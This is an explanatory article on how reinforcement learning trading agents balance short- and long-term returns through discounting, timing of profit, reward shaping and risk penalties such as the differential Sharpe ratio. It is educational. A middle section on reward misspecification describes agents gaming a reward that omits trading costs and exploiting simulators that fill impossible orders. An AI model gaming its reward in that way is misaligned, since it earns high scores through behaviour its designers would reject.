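# How Reinforcement Learning Trading Agents Weigh Short-Term Against Long-Term Returns

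## The trading task as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents to play board games, control machinery and trade. A trading agent decides at regular intervals how much of a stock, currency or commodity to hold.

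Trading seems well suited to reinforcement learning because profit is already a number and can serve as the reward. A trade that loses a little today may earn more next month, so an agent has to weigh short-term against long-term returns. How it does this depends on the reward its designer wrote and on how training adds up that reward over time.

An older approach trains a model to forecast prices and leaves the trading to a fixed rule. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (Felizardo, Costa and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 29 articles, argues that accurate forecasts may not be enough, because trading costs can cancel out the gains and each trade can affect what later trades earn. The effect on later trades depends on the market the agent faces, and is absent in the simplest market.

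### An agent that trades one stock

An agent might trade a single stock once a day. Each evening it chooses a position of +1, 0 or −1 units, which traders call long, flat and short, and holds it until the next evening. A long position gains a dollar when the price rises by a dollar. A short position gains when the price falls, because the agent borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. As Filos (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, a short position, unlike a long one, has no limit on its possible loss, because nothing caps the price of a share.

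*CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Neagu, Khan and Kosseim, 2026) describes nearly the same agent, built for a competition on Tesla shares and Bitcoin, except that it stakes its whole portfolio each day instead of one unit. This system is a practical example of the standard terms.

The state is the information the agent uses to make its choice. Here it is fifteen numbers, including the latest daily return (the percentage change in price), several indicators computed from past prices and trading volume, the date, a score for the tone of the day's news, and the agent's current position. In theory, a state should contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Past prices alone don't meet that standard, but Felizardo and colleagues note that researchers usually assume they do, as an approximation.

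The action is the new position. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, and in the one-share example the simplest choice is the day's profit:

rₜ₊₁ = aₜ · (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ)

where aₜ is the position chosen on day t and P is the price. If the price goes from $100 to $102, a long position earns a reward of 2 and a short position a reward of −2. A policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. "Go long after three falls in a row" would be a policy, though in most recent systems a neural network encodes the rule.

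Real markets add frictions. The lowest price at which the agent can buy is slightly higher than the highest price at which it can sell. This gap is called the spread, and an agent that buys and immediately sells again loses the spread. Large orders also move the price against whoever places them. This effect, called market impact, is negligible for an agent trading one share a day but may be large for one trading a million.

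Volatility measures how widely returns scatter around their average. It is the standard deviation of returns, usually scaled to a year. Tesla's annual volatility was about 60% over 2010–2022 and 35% in the competition's test period, which began in August 2025. Drawdown is the fall from a portfolio's highest value so far to a later low. One of the agents that Neagu and colleagues trained began the test short while Tesla was rising, and its $100,000 shrank to roughly $75,000 by November. It then went long and finished near $152,000. Its largest drawdown was 35.8%, more than the initial loss of about 25%, because drawdown is measured from the highest earlier value rather than the starting amount. An investor who held the shares throughout would have ended with less money but had a smaller maximum drawdown of 29.9%.

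### Value and the Bellman equation

An agent that acts every day collects a stream of rewards, and training needs a single number to maximise. The usual choice is the cumulative reward, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts; near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the next one. The value of a state, V(s), is the cumulative reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, and it depends on the policy the agent follows. For the best possible policy, value satisfies the Bellman equation:

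V(s) = maxₐ E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ]

In words, the value of today's state is tomorrow's expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, when the agent chooses the action that maximizes this sum. The short and long term conflict when an action raises one of these terms but lowers the other.

Q-learning solves this equation by repeated correction. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the cumulative reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it compares the old estimate with the reward it has just received plus γ times the best estimate for the new state, and moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum:

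Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

To trade, the agent picks the position with the highest Q-value. A table can store the estimated Q-values when there are only a handful of states, but with fifteen continuous inputs, a neural network estimates them instead.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without first estimating the value of each action. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a network, and gives each position a probability. After the agent trades for a while, the algorithm shifts θ in the direction that increases expected cumulative reward, which makes positions that preceded good results more likely. Q-learning in its usual form needs a short list of actions, while policy gradients can also handle a continuous choice, such as holding 0.37 of a unit. Felizardo and colleagues found policy gradients in almost half of the publications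 from the last five years they covered. Many systems combine the two approaches, using a learned value estimate to make policy updates more stable.

### When looking ahead makes no difference

Suppose the agent's orders do not move prices, trading is free, and the reward is the daily profit defined above, so that rewards simply add up. Write x for everything the agent knows about the market. The value of choosing position a is then

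Q(x, a) = a · E[Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ | x] + γ · E[V(xₜ₊₁) | x]

The agent's position affects only the first term. It doesn't change tomorrow's market information, and the agent can choose any position tomorrow evening at no cost, so the second term is the same for all three actions and can be ignored when comparing them. The best policy is therefore to go long if the expected price change is positive and short if it is negative.

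Suppose the expected rise is $0.40 and the expected value of tomorrow's state is $3. With γ = 0.9, the long, flat and short positions are worth $3.10, $2.70 and $2.30. With γ = 0.5 they are worth $1.90, $1.50 and $1.10, and with γ = 0 they are worth $0.40, $0 and −$0.40. The ranking is the same in each case, so a myopic policy, which maximises the next reward and ignores later ones, is optimal here whatever the value of γ. An agent that expects a fall tomorrow and a large rise over the following month can go short tonight without giving up any of the expected later gain, because it can switch to long tomorrow evening at no cost.

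This case is called a contextual bandit, a task in which an action affects only the next reward. Felizardo and colleagues sorted their articles by whether the state included information about the agent itself, such as its holdings or previous action, and classed those that used only market data as contextual bandits. Most of the articles did not specify which kind of problem the task was. This omission matters because how an agent weighs future rewards has no effect on the best policy in a true bandit problem.

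The γ term can still affect learning because it is equal across actions only on average. In any one sample it includes market noise, from which the agent has to separate the small effect of its own action. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, use the fact that a small investor's trades don't affect prices. One day's price change shows what every possible position would have earned, so the agent doesn't need to experiment to learn how prices behave. Their version of Q-learning updates all combinations of holding and action at once. They also prove, for a related algorithm that estimates the price process directly, that the reward lost while learning grows with the number of market states but hardly at all with the number of holdings or actions.

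### What ties one day to the next

Even if the agent's trades don't affect prices, a myopic policy may not be optimal. The argument for myopia also assumes that there are no transaction costs, that the agent can choose its position afresh each day, and that the total reward is the sum of the daily rewards. Real trading tasks usually violate at least one of these three assumptions.

Trading costs are the most common link between one action and later rewards. If changing position costs money, today's reward depends on yesterday's position and today's choice affects tomorrow's value, so the second term no longer cancels. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) treats trading without market impact as a problem of immediate reward, but notes that costs still connect one action with the next. This is why Neagu and colleagues, who charge 0.2% for each change of position during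 training, include the current position in the state. Without it, the agent couldn't tell whether an action would change its position and incur the cost.

Through market impact, a trade on one day can change the price on later days. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) studies a trader who must buy a given quantity over a fixed number of periods. It separates a permanent effect, which stays in the price for later trades, from a temporary one, which worsens only the price of the current trade. Maran and colleagues cite a classic result by Almgren and Chriss that, under mild assumptions, both effects can be moved into the reward, so that the agent's trades don't affect the price process. This is convenient for learning, but it doesn't make a myopic policy optimal, because the agent's holdings remain part of the state.

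Inventory links today's decision to tomorrow's even when trading is free. The agent in the example can switch from −1 to +1 overnight, but a trader who has 10,000 shares to sell by Friday, or whose order size is limited, starts tomorrow with whatever position today's trades leave. A limited budget has the same effect, since cash spent tonight cannot buy anything in the morning.

The agent's current wealth matters when the reward depends on it. For example, an agent that invests its whole portfolio has more to invest after a gain. Neagu and colleagues base their reward on the logarithm of portfolio growth, which turns this compounding into a sum of daily terms. Most other ways of valuing final wealth do not produce such a sum, and neither does a score such as the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility), which is calculated over a whole period.

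If other traders learn and adjust to what the agent does, today's trade changes how the market will respond tomorrow. *ABIDES-MARL* describes this problem as a game between several decision-makers.

### Wish, reward and policy

The designer still has to keep track of three things: what they want, the reward as written, and the policy that comes out of training. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on writing reward functions with language models, uses F for a fitness function that scores how well a policy does the task, R for the written reward, and π_R for the policy that a given algorithm produces from R in a given environment. Under these definitions, the policy depends on the algorithm and the environment as well as the reward, so the paper's claim that the choice of reward entirely determines the learned behavior seems too strong.

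Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the intended goal and the written reward. Suppose the designer of the one-share agent wants profit after costs but writes the reward as profit before costs. An agent that switches between long and short every evening may then maximize its reward while losing money after costs. Whether a reward is misspecified depends on whose goal it is judged against. The agents of Neagu and colleagues paid trading costs in training, but the competition deducted none when it scored them. The training reward therefore made them too reluctant to trade by the competition's standard, though an investor who pays real trading costs would fault the scoring rule instead.

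A policy can also perform poorly when its reward is reasonable. Neagu and colleagues rewarded returns above the market's, which suits the aim of beating an investor who buys and holds. On Tesla, one of their four algorithms had a reported gain of 114,462% over the training period but gained only 2.5% over the test period, while the share rose by 16.5%. The policy had fitted past prices and did not carry over to new ones, though nothing in the reward favoured that result.

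An under-trained agent and an agent with a faulty reward can look the same from the outside. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world where an agent should avoid pits. With a reward of +5 for falling into a pit, the trained agent sought out pits even though the best policy under that reward still avoided them. This was at first mistaken for a faulty reward, but the agent had not learned well enough. With a reward of +20, ending in the nearest pit became the best policy, and Q-learning found it in all ten runs. Better training fixes the under-trained agent, but it only makes an agent with a faulty reward more reliable at doing the wrong thing.

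Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designer would reject. It requires both a gap between the written reward and what the designer wants, and a policy that exploits the gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves out the second condition, saying that hacking occurs whenever the written reward far exceeds the true one for some state and action. By that definition, a reward can count as hacked before any agent has used it. The paper's measure of misalignment is more useful because it averages the size of the gap over the states and actions that a policy actually visits. For example, a reward that omits trading costs is misspecified, but the omission barely affects an agent that buys once and holds for a year.

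*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, distinguishes agents that game the training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their training environment. The day trader that keeps buying and selling because its training included no trading costs is gaming the signal. An agent breaks the limits of its environment if its simulator fills orders of any size at the last quoted price and it learns to profit from trades that no real market would accept.

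## Rewards based on profit and when the profit is counted

If an agent buys a share at $100 and still holds it when the price falls to $96, the designer has to decide whether the reward should include the $4 paper loss immediately or only when the agent sells. The designer also chooses whether to count profit in dollars or percentages, and whether to subtract the market's return.

### Four rewards on one price path

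The daily reward in the one-share example, aₜ · (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ), is mark-to-market profit, which is the change in a portfolio's value at current prices, whether or not the agent sold anything.

Realised profit counts only when the agent closes a position. If the agent comes into the evening of day t with a position aₜ₋₁ that it opened at price b, then

rₜ₊₁ = aₜ₋₁ · (Pₜ − b) if it closes the position that evening, and 0 otherwise.

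The log return uses the value W of the whole portfolio:

rₜ₊₁ = log(Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ)

A benchmark-relative reward subtracts the log return from simply holding the asset:

rₜ₊₁ = log(Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ) − log(Pₜ₊₁ / Pₜ)

Suppose trading is free and an agent with $100 buys one share at $100. It holds the share while the price falls to $96 and then rises to $108. It sells at $108 and stays out of the market while the price falls to $102.

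| Step | Price | Position | Mark-to-market | Realised | Log return | Relative to holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 → 96 | long | −4 | 0 | −0.041 | 0 |
| 2 | 96 → 108 | long | +12 | 0 | +0.118 | 0 |
| 3 | 108 → 102 | flat | 0 | +8 | 0 | +0.057 |
| Total | | | 8 | 8 | 0.077 | 0.057 |

The agent sells at the start of step 3, so the realised profit is counted in that step. Mark-to-market and realised profit have the same total and differ only in timing. The log returns add up to log 1.08, an 8% gain. They measure each change in proportion to wealth, which also builds in a particular attitude to risk. The benchmark-relative rewards add up to log(1.08/1.02), because an investor who held throughout would have gained 2%. All of that reward comes from the step in which the price fell while the agent owned nothing.

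*FinRL Contests* (2025), which describes a series of benchmark competitions, uses the change in total asset value, or mark-to-market profit, as the reward. The designer must still choose a price at which to value the holdings. This choice matters most for a market maker, a trader who constantly offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) uses the mid-price, halfway between the best buying and selling offers. Its reward combines how much better than the mid-price the agent traded with the change in value of what it already held. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) instead uses prices at which the agent could close its position.

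If other traders will buy at $99 and sell at $101, an agent that buys at $101 immediately records a loss of $1 if it values the asset at the $100 mid-price, or $2 if it uses the $99 it could sell for. If it then sells at $99, its total loss is $2 under either method. Using the selling price records the full cost of selling when the agent buys, rather than leaving part of it until the agent sells.

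### Paying only at the close of a trade

When future rewards are discounted, a reward based on realised profit gives the agent a reason to delay closing losing trades, because a later loss counts for less. Realised profit otherwise seems the more cautious measure, since it leaves out paper gains, which can vanish.

Suppose prices have no trend, so the best forecast of any future price is today's price. An agent whose position shows a profit of x can close it now and receive a reward of x, or wait k steps and expect a discounted reward of γᵏ·x. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 10 lowers the agent's total reward by 10 if taken now, but by only 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 3.7, if taken 100 steps later. A gain of 10 shrinks in the same way if the agent waits. The agent therefore holds losing positions and closes winning ones, though neither choice changes its expected profit in dollars.

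The agent can do better still by waiting for a recovery instead of a fixed date. Suppose the price moves up or down by $1 at each step with equal probability, and the agent may make one trade, at no cost and with no deadline. If it plans to sell once it is h dollars ahead, the sale has an average discount of λʰ, where

λ = (1 − √(1 − γ²)) / γ ≈ 0.868 for γ = 0.99.

The product h·λʰ is largest at h = 7, where it is about 2.59, so the best policy is to buy, sell at a gain of $7 and never sell at a loss. The agent values this trade at about $2.59, although the trade's expected profit at any fixed date is zero. If the price falls $10 below the purchase price, selling gives a reward of −10, while holding is still worth about +0.63. With a mark-to-market reward, holding and selling would both be worth zero from that point on, because earlier rewards already included the loss.

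Barberis and Xiong (2008), in *Realization Utility*, studied the same incentive in a model of human investors. Their investor discounts the future and feels satisfaction or pain at each sale, equal to the gain or loss on it. A sudden need for cash occasionally forces a sale. They proved that such an investor never chooses to sell at a loss. The investor also likes volatile stocks, and may buy one with a lower expected return than a safe asset, because he can take large gains soon and put off selling at a large loss.

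Economists call the habit of selling winners more readily than losers the disposition effect. Barberis (2020) stresses that rewarding profit at the sale produces this effect only when combined with discounting or another assumption, such as different attitudes to gains and losses. This fits the calculation above, where the reason to wait disappears without discounting (γ = 1). The effect also doesn't prove that a trader has this kind of reward, since *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports it in language models that no one had trained on realised profit.

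Some recent reinforcement learning work combines discounting with a reward given only at the end of a trade. Zhao, Tse and Zheng (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Speculative Trading under Exploratory Framework*, train an agent to choose when to enter and leave a single trade. The agent receives a reward only when it leaves, and a trade it never leaves counts as zero. They note that without discounting, losses could no longer be "infinitely deferred and discounted away". They apply this to bets on the gap between two related stock prices, which tends to return to its average, so waiting out a loss is often sensible. On a stock with no such tendency, the same objective would favour waiting even with no reason to expect a recovery.

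A deadline for closing positions limits how much an agent can reduce the weight of a loss by delaying it. If the simulator closes every position after 20 steps, the reduction is at most 18% for an agent with γ = 0.99. But if the simulator stops and ignores open positions, the agent can keep a loss out of its score altogether by holding the position open, even at γ = 1.

### Unrealised profit as a shaping term

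Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make learning easier. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The optimal policy stays the same. The reason is that the added terms cancel when the agent sums them with discounting: each +γΦ(s′) meets a −Φ(s′), multiplied by γ, at the next step. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, provided the potential is zero at the end or discounting shrinks the last term away, and no action can change the starting state. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. An added reward of any other form may change the optimal policy, unless something more is known about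 the task.

A good potential Φ can turn a long-term problem into a short-term one. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* consider the case where Φ is the optimal value function. Every state then has a value of zero under the new reward. The best action has an expected reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so even a myopic agent would choose correctly. Designers don't know the optimal value function in advance, but they can choose a rough substitute.

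For a trading agent, an obvious candidate is the unrealised profit on the open position. In the table above it starts at 0, moves to −4 and then +8, and returns to 0 after the sale. Its changes are −4, +12 and −8. Adding them to the realised rewards of 0, 0 and 8 gives −4, 12 and 0, which are the mark-to-market rewards. The same identity holds for any sequence of trades:

mark-to-market = realised + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

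At γ = 1 this is exactly the form that the theorem allows, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies as long as the agent closes its last position. Below 1, the identity contains an extra term:

mark-to-market = realised + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)·Φ(s′)

The term in square brackets does not change the best policy. The last term acts like interest. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives 1% of its paper profit at every step, or pays 1% of its paper loss. Under the realised reward, putting off a loss of 10 by one step saves 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. The interest on the loss is also 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. If a designer instead shaped the realised reward with the theorem's discounted formula, the agent would learn faster but still prefer to hold losing positions, because the theorem guarantees that this shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

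*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) uses the undiscounted version. Its market maker makes 20 decisions over ten simulated minutes and must then sell whatever it holds. The reward is cash received minus cash spent, plus the change in the value of the inventory. The inventory terms cancel over the whole run, but without them the reward would not reflect the effect of price changes on the inventory until the end.

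The lack of discounting also matters here, because discounting would bias a cash reward towards short positions even when the price does not change. With γ = 0.99, an agent that bought at $100 and sold at $100 one step later would score −100 + 99 = −1, while an agent that sold first and bought back one step later at the same price would score 100 − 99 = +1.

### Delayed credit and hindsight bonuses

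Even when two rewards have the same optimal policy, one may be much harder to learn from. Under the realised reward, an agent that holds a share for 100 steps receives about 99 zeros and then the profit or loss from the sale, which makes it hard to tell which decisions produced that result. In basic Q-learning, the reward from the sale first changes the estimate for the last state, then spreads back through earlier states as the agent revisits them. Under the mark-to-market reward, the agent receives a separate result immediately after each decision.

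*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) describes a market maker that learned from realised profit and repeatedly earned exactly zero. The paper attributes this to the agent setting prices at which few others would trade. Under this reward, doing nothing scores better than trading at a loss. A second agent, which was also penalised for holding too much inventory or too little cash, earned consistently more. The comparison shows that the penalty helped, but it does not test the effect of when profit is counted, because both agents learned from realised profit.

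Sun, He and colleagues (2022), in *DeepScalper*, argue that mark-to-market reward has its own weakness, since agents become absorbed in small price movements and miss the trend of the day. Their agent trades financial futures minute by minute and closes all positions by the evening. During training, they add a hindsight bonus to the usual profit after fees:

bonus = w · aₜ · (Pₜ₊ₕ − Pₜ)

Here h is a number of minutes and w is a weight. Past data include the later prices, so the training program can calculate the bonus even though a live trader could not. Sun and colleagues left the bonus out when they tested the agent.

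The bonus can reward an agent for profit it never made. Suppose the agent buys at $100 and sells a minute later at $101, and the price reaches $110 within the chosen horizon. With w = 0.1, it earns $1 of profit and a bonus of 1. This bonus is not a difference of potentials, so it can change the optimal policy. If the agent expects the price to fall $0.05 in the next minute but rise $1 over three hours, a long position scores −0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05, and the agent goes long. If trading were free, it would do better to go short for a minute and then switch. The bonus makes more sense when fees discourage switching, or when one-minute price changes are too noisy to learn from.

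Sun and colleagues compared versions with and without the bonus on two Chinese stock-index futures and four government bond futures. They averaged results over five training runs with different random seeds and used fivefold leverage, which magnified gains and losses. Fees were 0.0023% of the trade for stock-index futures and 0.0003% for bond futures. On the stock-index test, from January to April 2020, the average return was 12.7% with the bonus and 8.2% without it. On the bond test, from the end of April to mid-July 2020, the average return was 4.8% with the bonus and 3.4% without it.

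They report the improvement as statistically significant, but the stock-index difference of 4.6 points is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. The version with the bonus also had two more settings to tune. Its best weight, 0.1, was the largest they tried, and its best horizon was 180 minutes.

### Measuring profit against the market

Neagu and colleagues trained their Tesla and Bitcoin agents on the benchmark-relative reward. This reward has the same best policy as plain log return. A small trader cannot affect the market's return, so subtracting it changes every policy's expected score by the same amount, at any γ. At γ = 1, the subtraction is also a shaping term with −log P as the potential. Below 1, it no longer fits the shaping theorem's formula, so the equivalence depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't move prices.

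Neagu and colleagues say that subtracting the market's log return from the reward makes training less noisy, but this is true only for an agent that is long most of the time. If the market's log return on a given day is m, the subtraction changes a long agent's reward from m to 0, which removes all the noise. It changes a flat agent's reward from 0 to −m, and a short agent's from about −m to about −2m. Early in training, when an agent tries positions more or less at random, the subtraction makes the reward noisier.

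A reward measured relative to the market can be positive even when an agent loses money. In the Bitcoin test, Bitcoin fell by 34.3% and one of the four agents lost 33.8%, so that agent's cumulative reward would still be slightly positive. That is a success for a fund that promises to beat the market, but hardly for someone investing their savings. All four agents learned from the same reward, so their results can't show whether subtracting the market's return improved training.

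### Experiments that change the reward

An agent sometimes scores better when it is trained on a reward that differs from the final score. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four rewards for a market maker over 150 test sessions, keeping the other settings as similar as possible. Agents trained on plain profit did much worse than those trained on rewards that took inventory into account, even when the score was mark-to-market profit. A likely reason is that price swings on a large inventory obscure the small, steady profits from the spread.

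However, adding more terms does not reliably help. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, built a reward with 11 parts for trading euros against dollars on hourly data and switched the parts on in turn. The simulator charged the spread, commissions and the cost of holding positions overnight. Extra penalties sometimes improved the result and sometimes made it worse. Saidd notes that penalties for drawdown or frequent trading are generally not potential-based, so each one can change the optimal policy. The agent earned 57.1% with the full reward, but this result comes from one seed and the same prices the agent trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in future trading.

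In the bachelor's thesis *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, Bertašius (2025) compared profit measures more directly by training the same Q-learning network and changing only the reward. The training used 15-minute euro-dollar prices from 2022 to 2025, with γ = 0.99 and five seeds, and included both commissions and the spread. The agent learned most smoothly from the dollar change in account value, while log and percentage changes gave erratic results early on. The best dollar-change agents gained 9.3% on average over the evaluation period. That figure is probably too high because Bertašius picked the best version from each run by its results on the evaluation data.

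The three rewards were also nearly proportional to one another because the account stayed fairly close to its starting value of about $10,000. A $10 gain is a reward of 10 in dollars but about 0.001 as a log return. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change how a neural network learns at a fixed learning rate. The smoother training may therefore be due more to the size of the rewards than to any advantage of counting profit in dollars.

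## Rewards that penalise risk

A reward equal to profit ignores risk. Suppose one policy earns $1 every day, while another gains $101 or loses $99 with equal probability. Both earn $1 a day on average, so an agent that maximises expected profit values them equally, though most investors would prefer the steady one.

Using plain profit as the reward also pushes an agent towards extreme positions. If a share is expected to rise by $0.40, every extra share adds $0.40 to the expected reward, so the best position is the largest one the simulator allows. Using log return instead makes the agent more cautious, but the designer can't adjust how cautious. A separate penalty for risk at each step lets the designer adjust this.

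### The quadratic penalty

The simplest penalty grows with the square of the distance between a step's profit and its average:

rₜ₊₁ = δWₜ₊₁ − (κ/2)·(δWₜ₊₁ − μ)²

Here δW is the change in the portfolio's value, μ is the average change, and κ is risk aversion, the weight on the penalty. With κ = 0.0001, the steady policy still earns a reward of 1 a day. The gamble's result is always $100 away from its average, so the penalty is 0.5 and the reward averages only 0.5.

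With this penalty, each position has a best size, because expected profit grows in proportion to the position while variance grows with its square. If one share has expected profit m and variance v, the best holding is m/(κv) shares. For an expected rise of $0.40, a standard deviation of $2 and κ = 0.05, that is two shares. Doubling κ halves the holding. Because profit is measured in dollars, an investor with ten times the money who wants the same proportions needs a κ one tenth as large.

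Many investors care more about their final wealth than about the ups and downs along the way. The usual way to express this is the mean-variance objective:

E[W_T] − (κ/2)·Var[W_T]

Final wealth is starting wealth plus the profit from each step, so its variance is the sum of the variances of those profits plus twice the covariance of each pair. The quadratic rewards include the variances but not the covariances. If profits at different steps are uncorrelated and μ is the true expected profit at every step, the rewards at γ = 1 add up to the mean-variance objective, apart from the constant starting wealth.

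An error in μ usually matters little over short steps. For a portfolio with an average daily return of 0.04% and a standard deviation of 1%, setting μ to zero increases the penalty by less than 0.2%. Correlation between steps can matter far more. Suppose an agent is equally likely to gain or lose $10 on each of two days, so the daily variances add up to 200. If the second day always repeats the first, the variance of the total is 400. If the second day always reverses the first, the total is always zero, but the reward still includes a penalty for each day. The quadratic reward understates the risk of a policy whose losses tend to follow losses and overstates the risk of one whose losses soon reverse.

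Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading*, used a quadratic objective for agents that traded currencies once a day. Over a seven-year test, the agents made a compound return of 9.3% after trading and funding costs. Their information ratio (the average return in excess of a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that excess) was 0.52. Earlier work with a Sharpe-based reward had mixed results on currencies, but Borrageiro and his co-authors also changed the inputs and the learning method, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

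### Deriving the differential Sharpe ratio

A designer who uses the Sharpe ratio doesn't have to choose κ, which is the reason Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2023) give for using it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*. However, the ratio describes a whole period, while the agent needs a reward at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, Moody and Saffell therefore reward the agent for the effect of its latest return on a running estimate of the ratio.

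Let R be the portfolio's return above the risk-free rate. The training program keeps running averages of R and of R²:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + η·(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁)

Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + η·(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)

The small number η sets how quickly old returns fade. Sood and colleagues use about 1/252, because a year has about 252 trading days. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the running Sharpe ratio is

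Sₜ = Aₜ / √(Bₜ − Aₜ²)

If η were zero, a new return would leave this ratio unchanged. For a small η, the change is roughly proportional to η, so Sₜ ≈ Sₜ₋₁ + η·Dₜ. The reward is Dₜ, the derivative of the ratio with respect to η at η = 0. To find it, take the sensitivity of S to each average:

∂S/∂A = B / (B − A²)^(3/2)

∂S/∂B = −A / [2·(B − A²)^(3/2)]

Multiplying each sensitivity by the change in its average and adding the results gives the differential Sharpe ratio:

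Dₜ = [ Bₜ₋₁·(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁) − ½·Aₜ₋₁·(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁) ] / (Bₜ₋₁ − Aₜ₋₁²)^(3/2)

If A = 0.001 and B = 0.0002, the average daily return is 0.1% and the standard deviation is about 1.4%. A return of 1% then gives a reward of about 0.66, and a return of 5% gives about 3.08. A loss of 1% gives about −0.77, slightly larger in magnitude than the reward for a 1% gain.

### Why large gains can lower the reward

The reward depends on the return R through B·R − ½·A·R², which rises until R reaches B/A, here 20%, and then falls. A 40% gain earns −0.04, the same as a return of zero. Borrageiro and his co-authors give this as a reason for preferring a quadratic objective. A quadratic objective also peaks, at 1/κ above the average, but the designer can move the peak by changing κ.

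The peak lies S + 1/S standard deviations above zero, where S is the Sharpe ratio per step. In the example that is about 14 standard deviations, and a diversified stock portfolio will almost never gain that much in a day. The peak is closer to zero when steps are longer or the policy is better. At a Sharpe ratio of 1 per step, any return above two standard deviations is past the peak.

The ordinary Sharpe ratio can also rise when a portfolio's owner throws away gains. Suppose a portfolio returns −1%, 2% or 20% with equal probability. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.75. If the owner throws away the part of any return above 5%, the ratio rises to 0.82, although the owner is never better off and sometimes much worse off. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) proposes to score a portfolio by the highest Sharpe ratio its owner could reach by discarding gains. Both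 versions of this portfolio would then score 0.82, so discarding gains would no longer raise the score.

The differential Sharpe ratio also favours gambling when the running average return, A, is negative. With A = −0.001 and the same B, a bet that gains or loses 5% with equal probability has an average reward of 0.48, while doing nothing gets a reward of 0.04. When A is +0.001, the same bet averages −0.48. Because the reward for a given return depends on A and B, the state should include both so that the agent can tell these situations apart.

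### Downside deviation and drawdown

Many investors object to losses rather than to variation as such. Downside deviation, d, counts only losses. Its square is the running average of R² with every gain entered as zero. Replacing the standard deviation with d gives the ratio A/d, a relative of the Sortino ratio. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, turn it into a step-by-step reward with the same first-order expansion:

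for a gain: (R − A/2) / d

for a loss: (R − A/2) / d − A·R² / (2d³)

The table compares the two rewards for A = 0.001, with B = 0.0002 and d = 0.01.

| Return | Differential Sharpe | Differential downside |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | −4.04 | −6.30 |
| −1% | −0.77 | −1.10 |
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 3.08 | 4.95 |
| 20% | 7.09 | 19.95 |
| 40% | −0.04 | 39.95 |

The downside reward never falls as gains grow, but it does not account for how those gains came about. A policy that took large risks and happened to win therefore looks safe.

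Downside deviation also ignores the order of losses. Ten losses of 1% affect it equally whether they are scattered over a year or consecutive, but ten consecutive losses produce a drawdown of nearly 10%. Liu and Yang considered a drawdown measure and found it cumbersome to optimise. Drawdown depends on the portfolio's highest value so far, which the agent has to remember.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) offers a general way to handle such measures. At each step the agent receives the change in the score so far as its reward, and the state includes any running figures needed to calculate it. At γ = 1, these rewards add up to the final score. For maximum drawdown, the agent would receive a penalty only when the drawdown exceeded its previous maximum. If a portfolio goes from $100 to $90, $96 and $85,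 the penalties are 10 percentage points, zero and 5. The agent could then risk another 15% drawdown from a later peak without any further penalty. Penalising the current drawdown at every step would discourage this, but the total penalty would also depend on how long the drawdown lasts.

In a spacecraft-landing simulation, Nägele and colleagues compared a penalty on maximum speed with a penalty on squared speed at every step. The agent penalised on maximum speed consistently found a better balance between keeping that speed low and landing well. This is some reason to optimise a maximum directly, though the simulation lacked the noise of a market.

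### Experiments on stocks and portfolios

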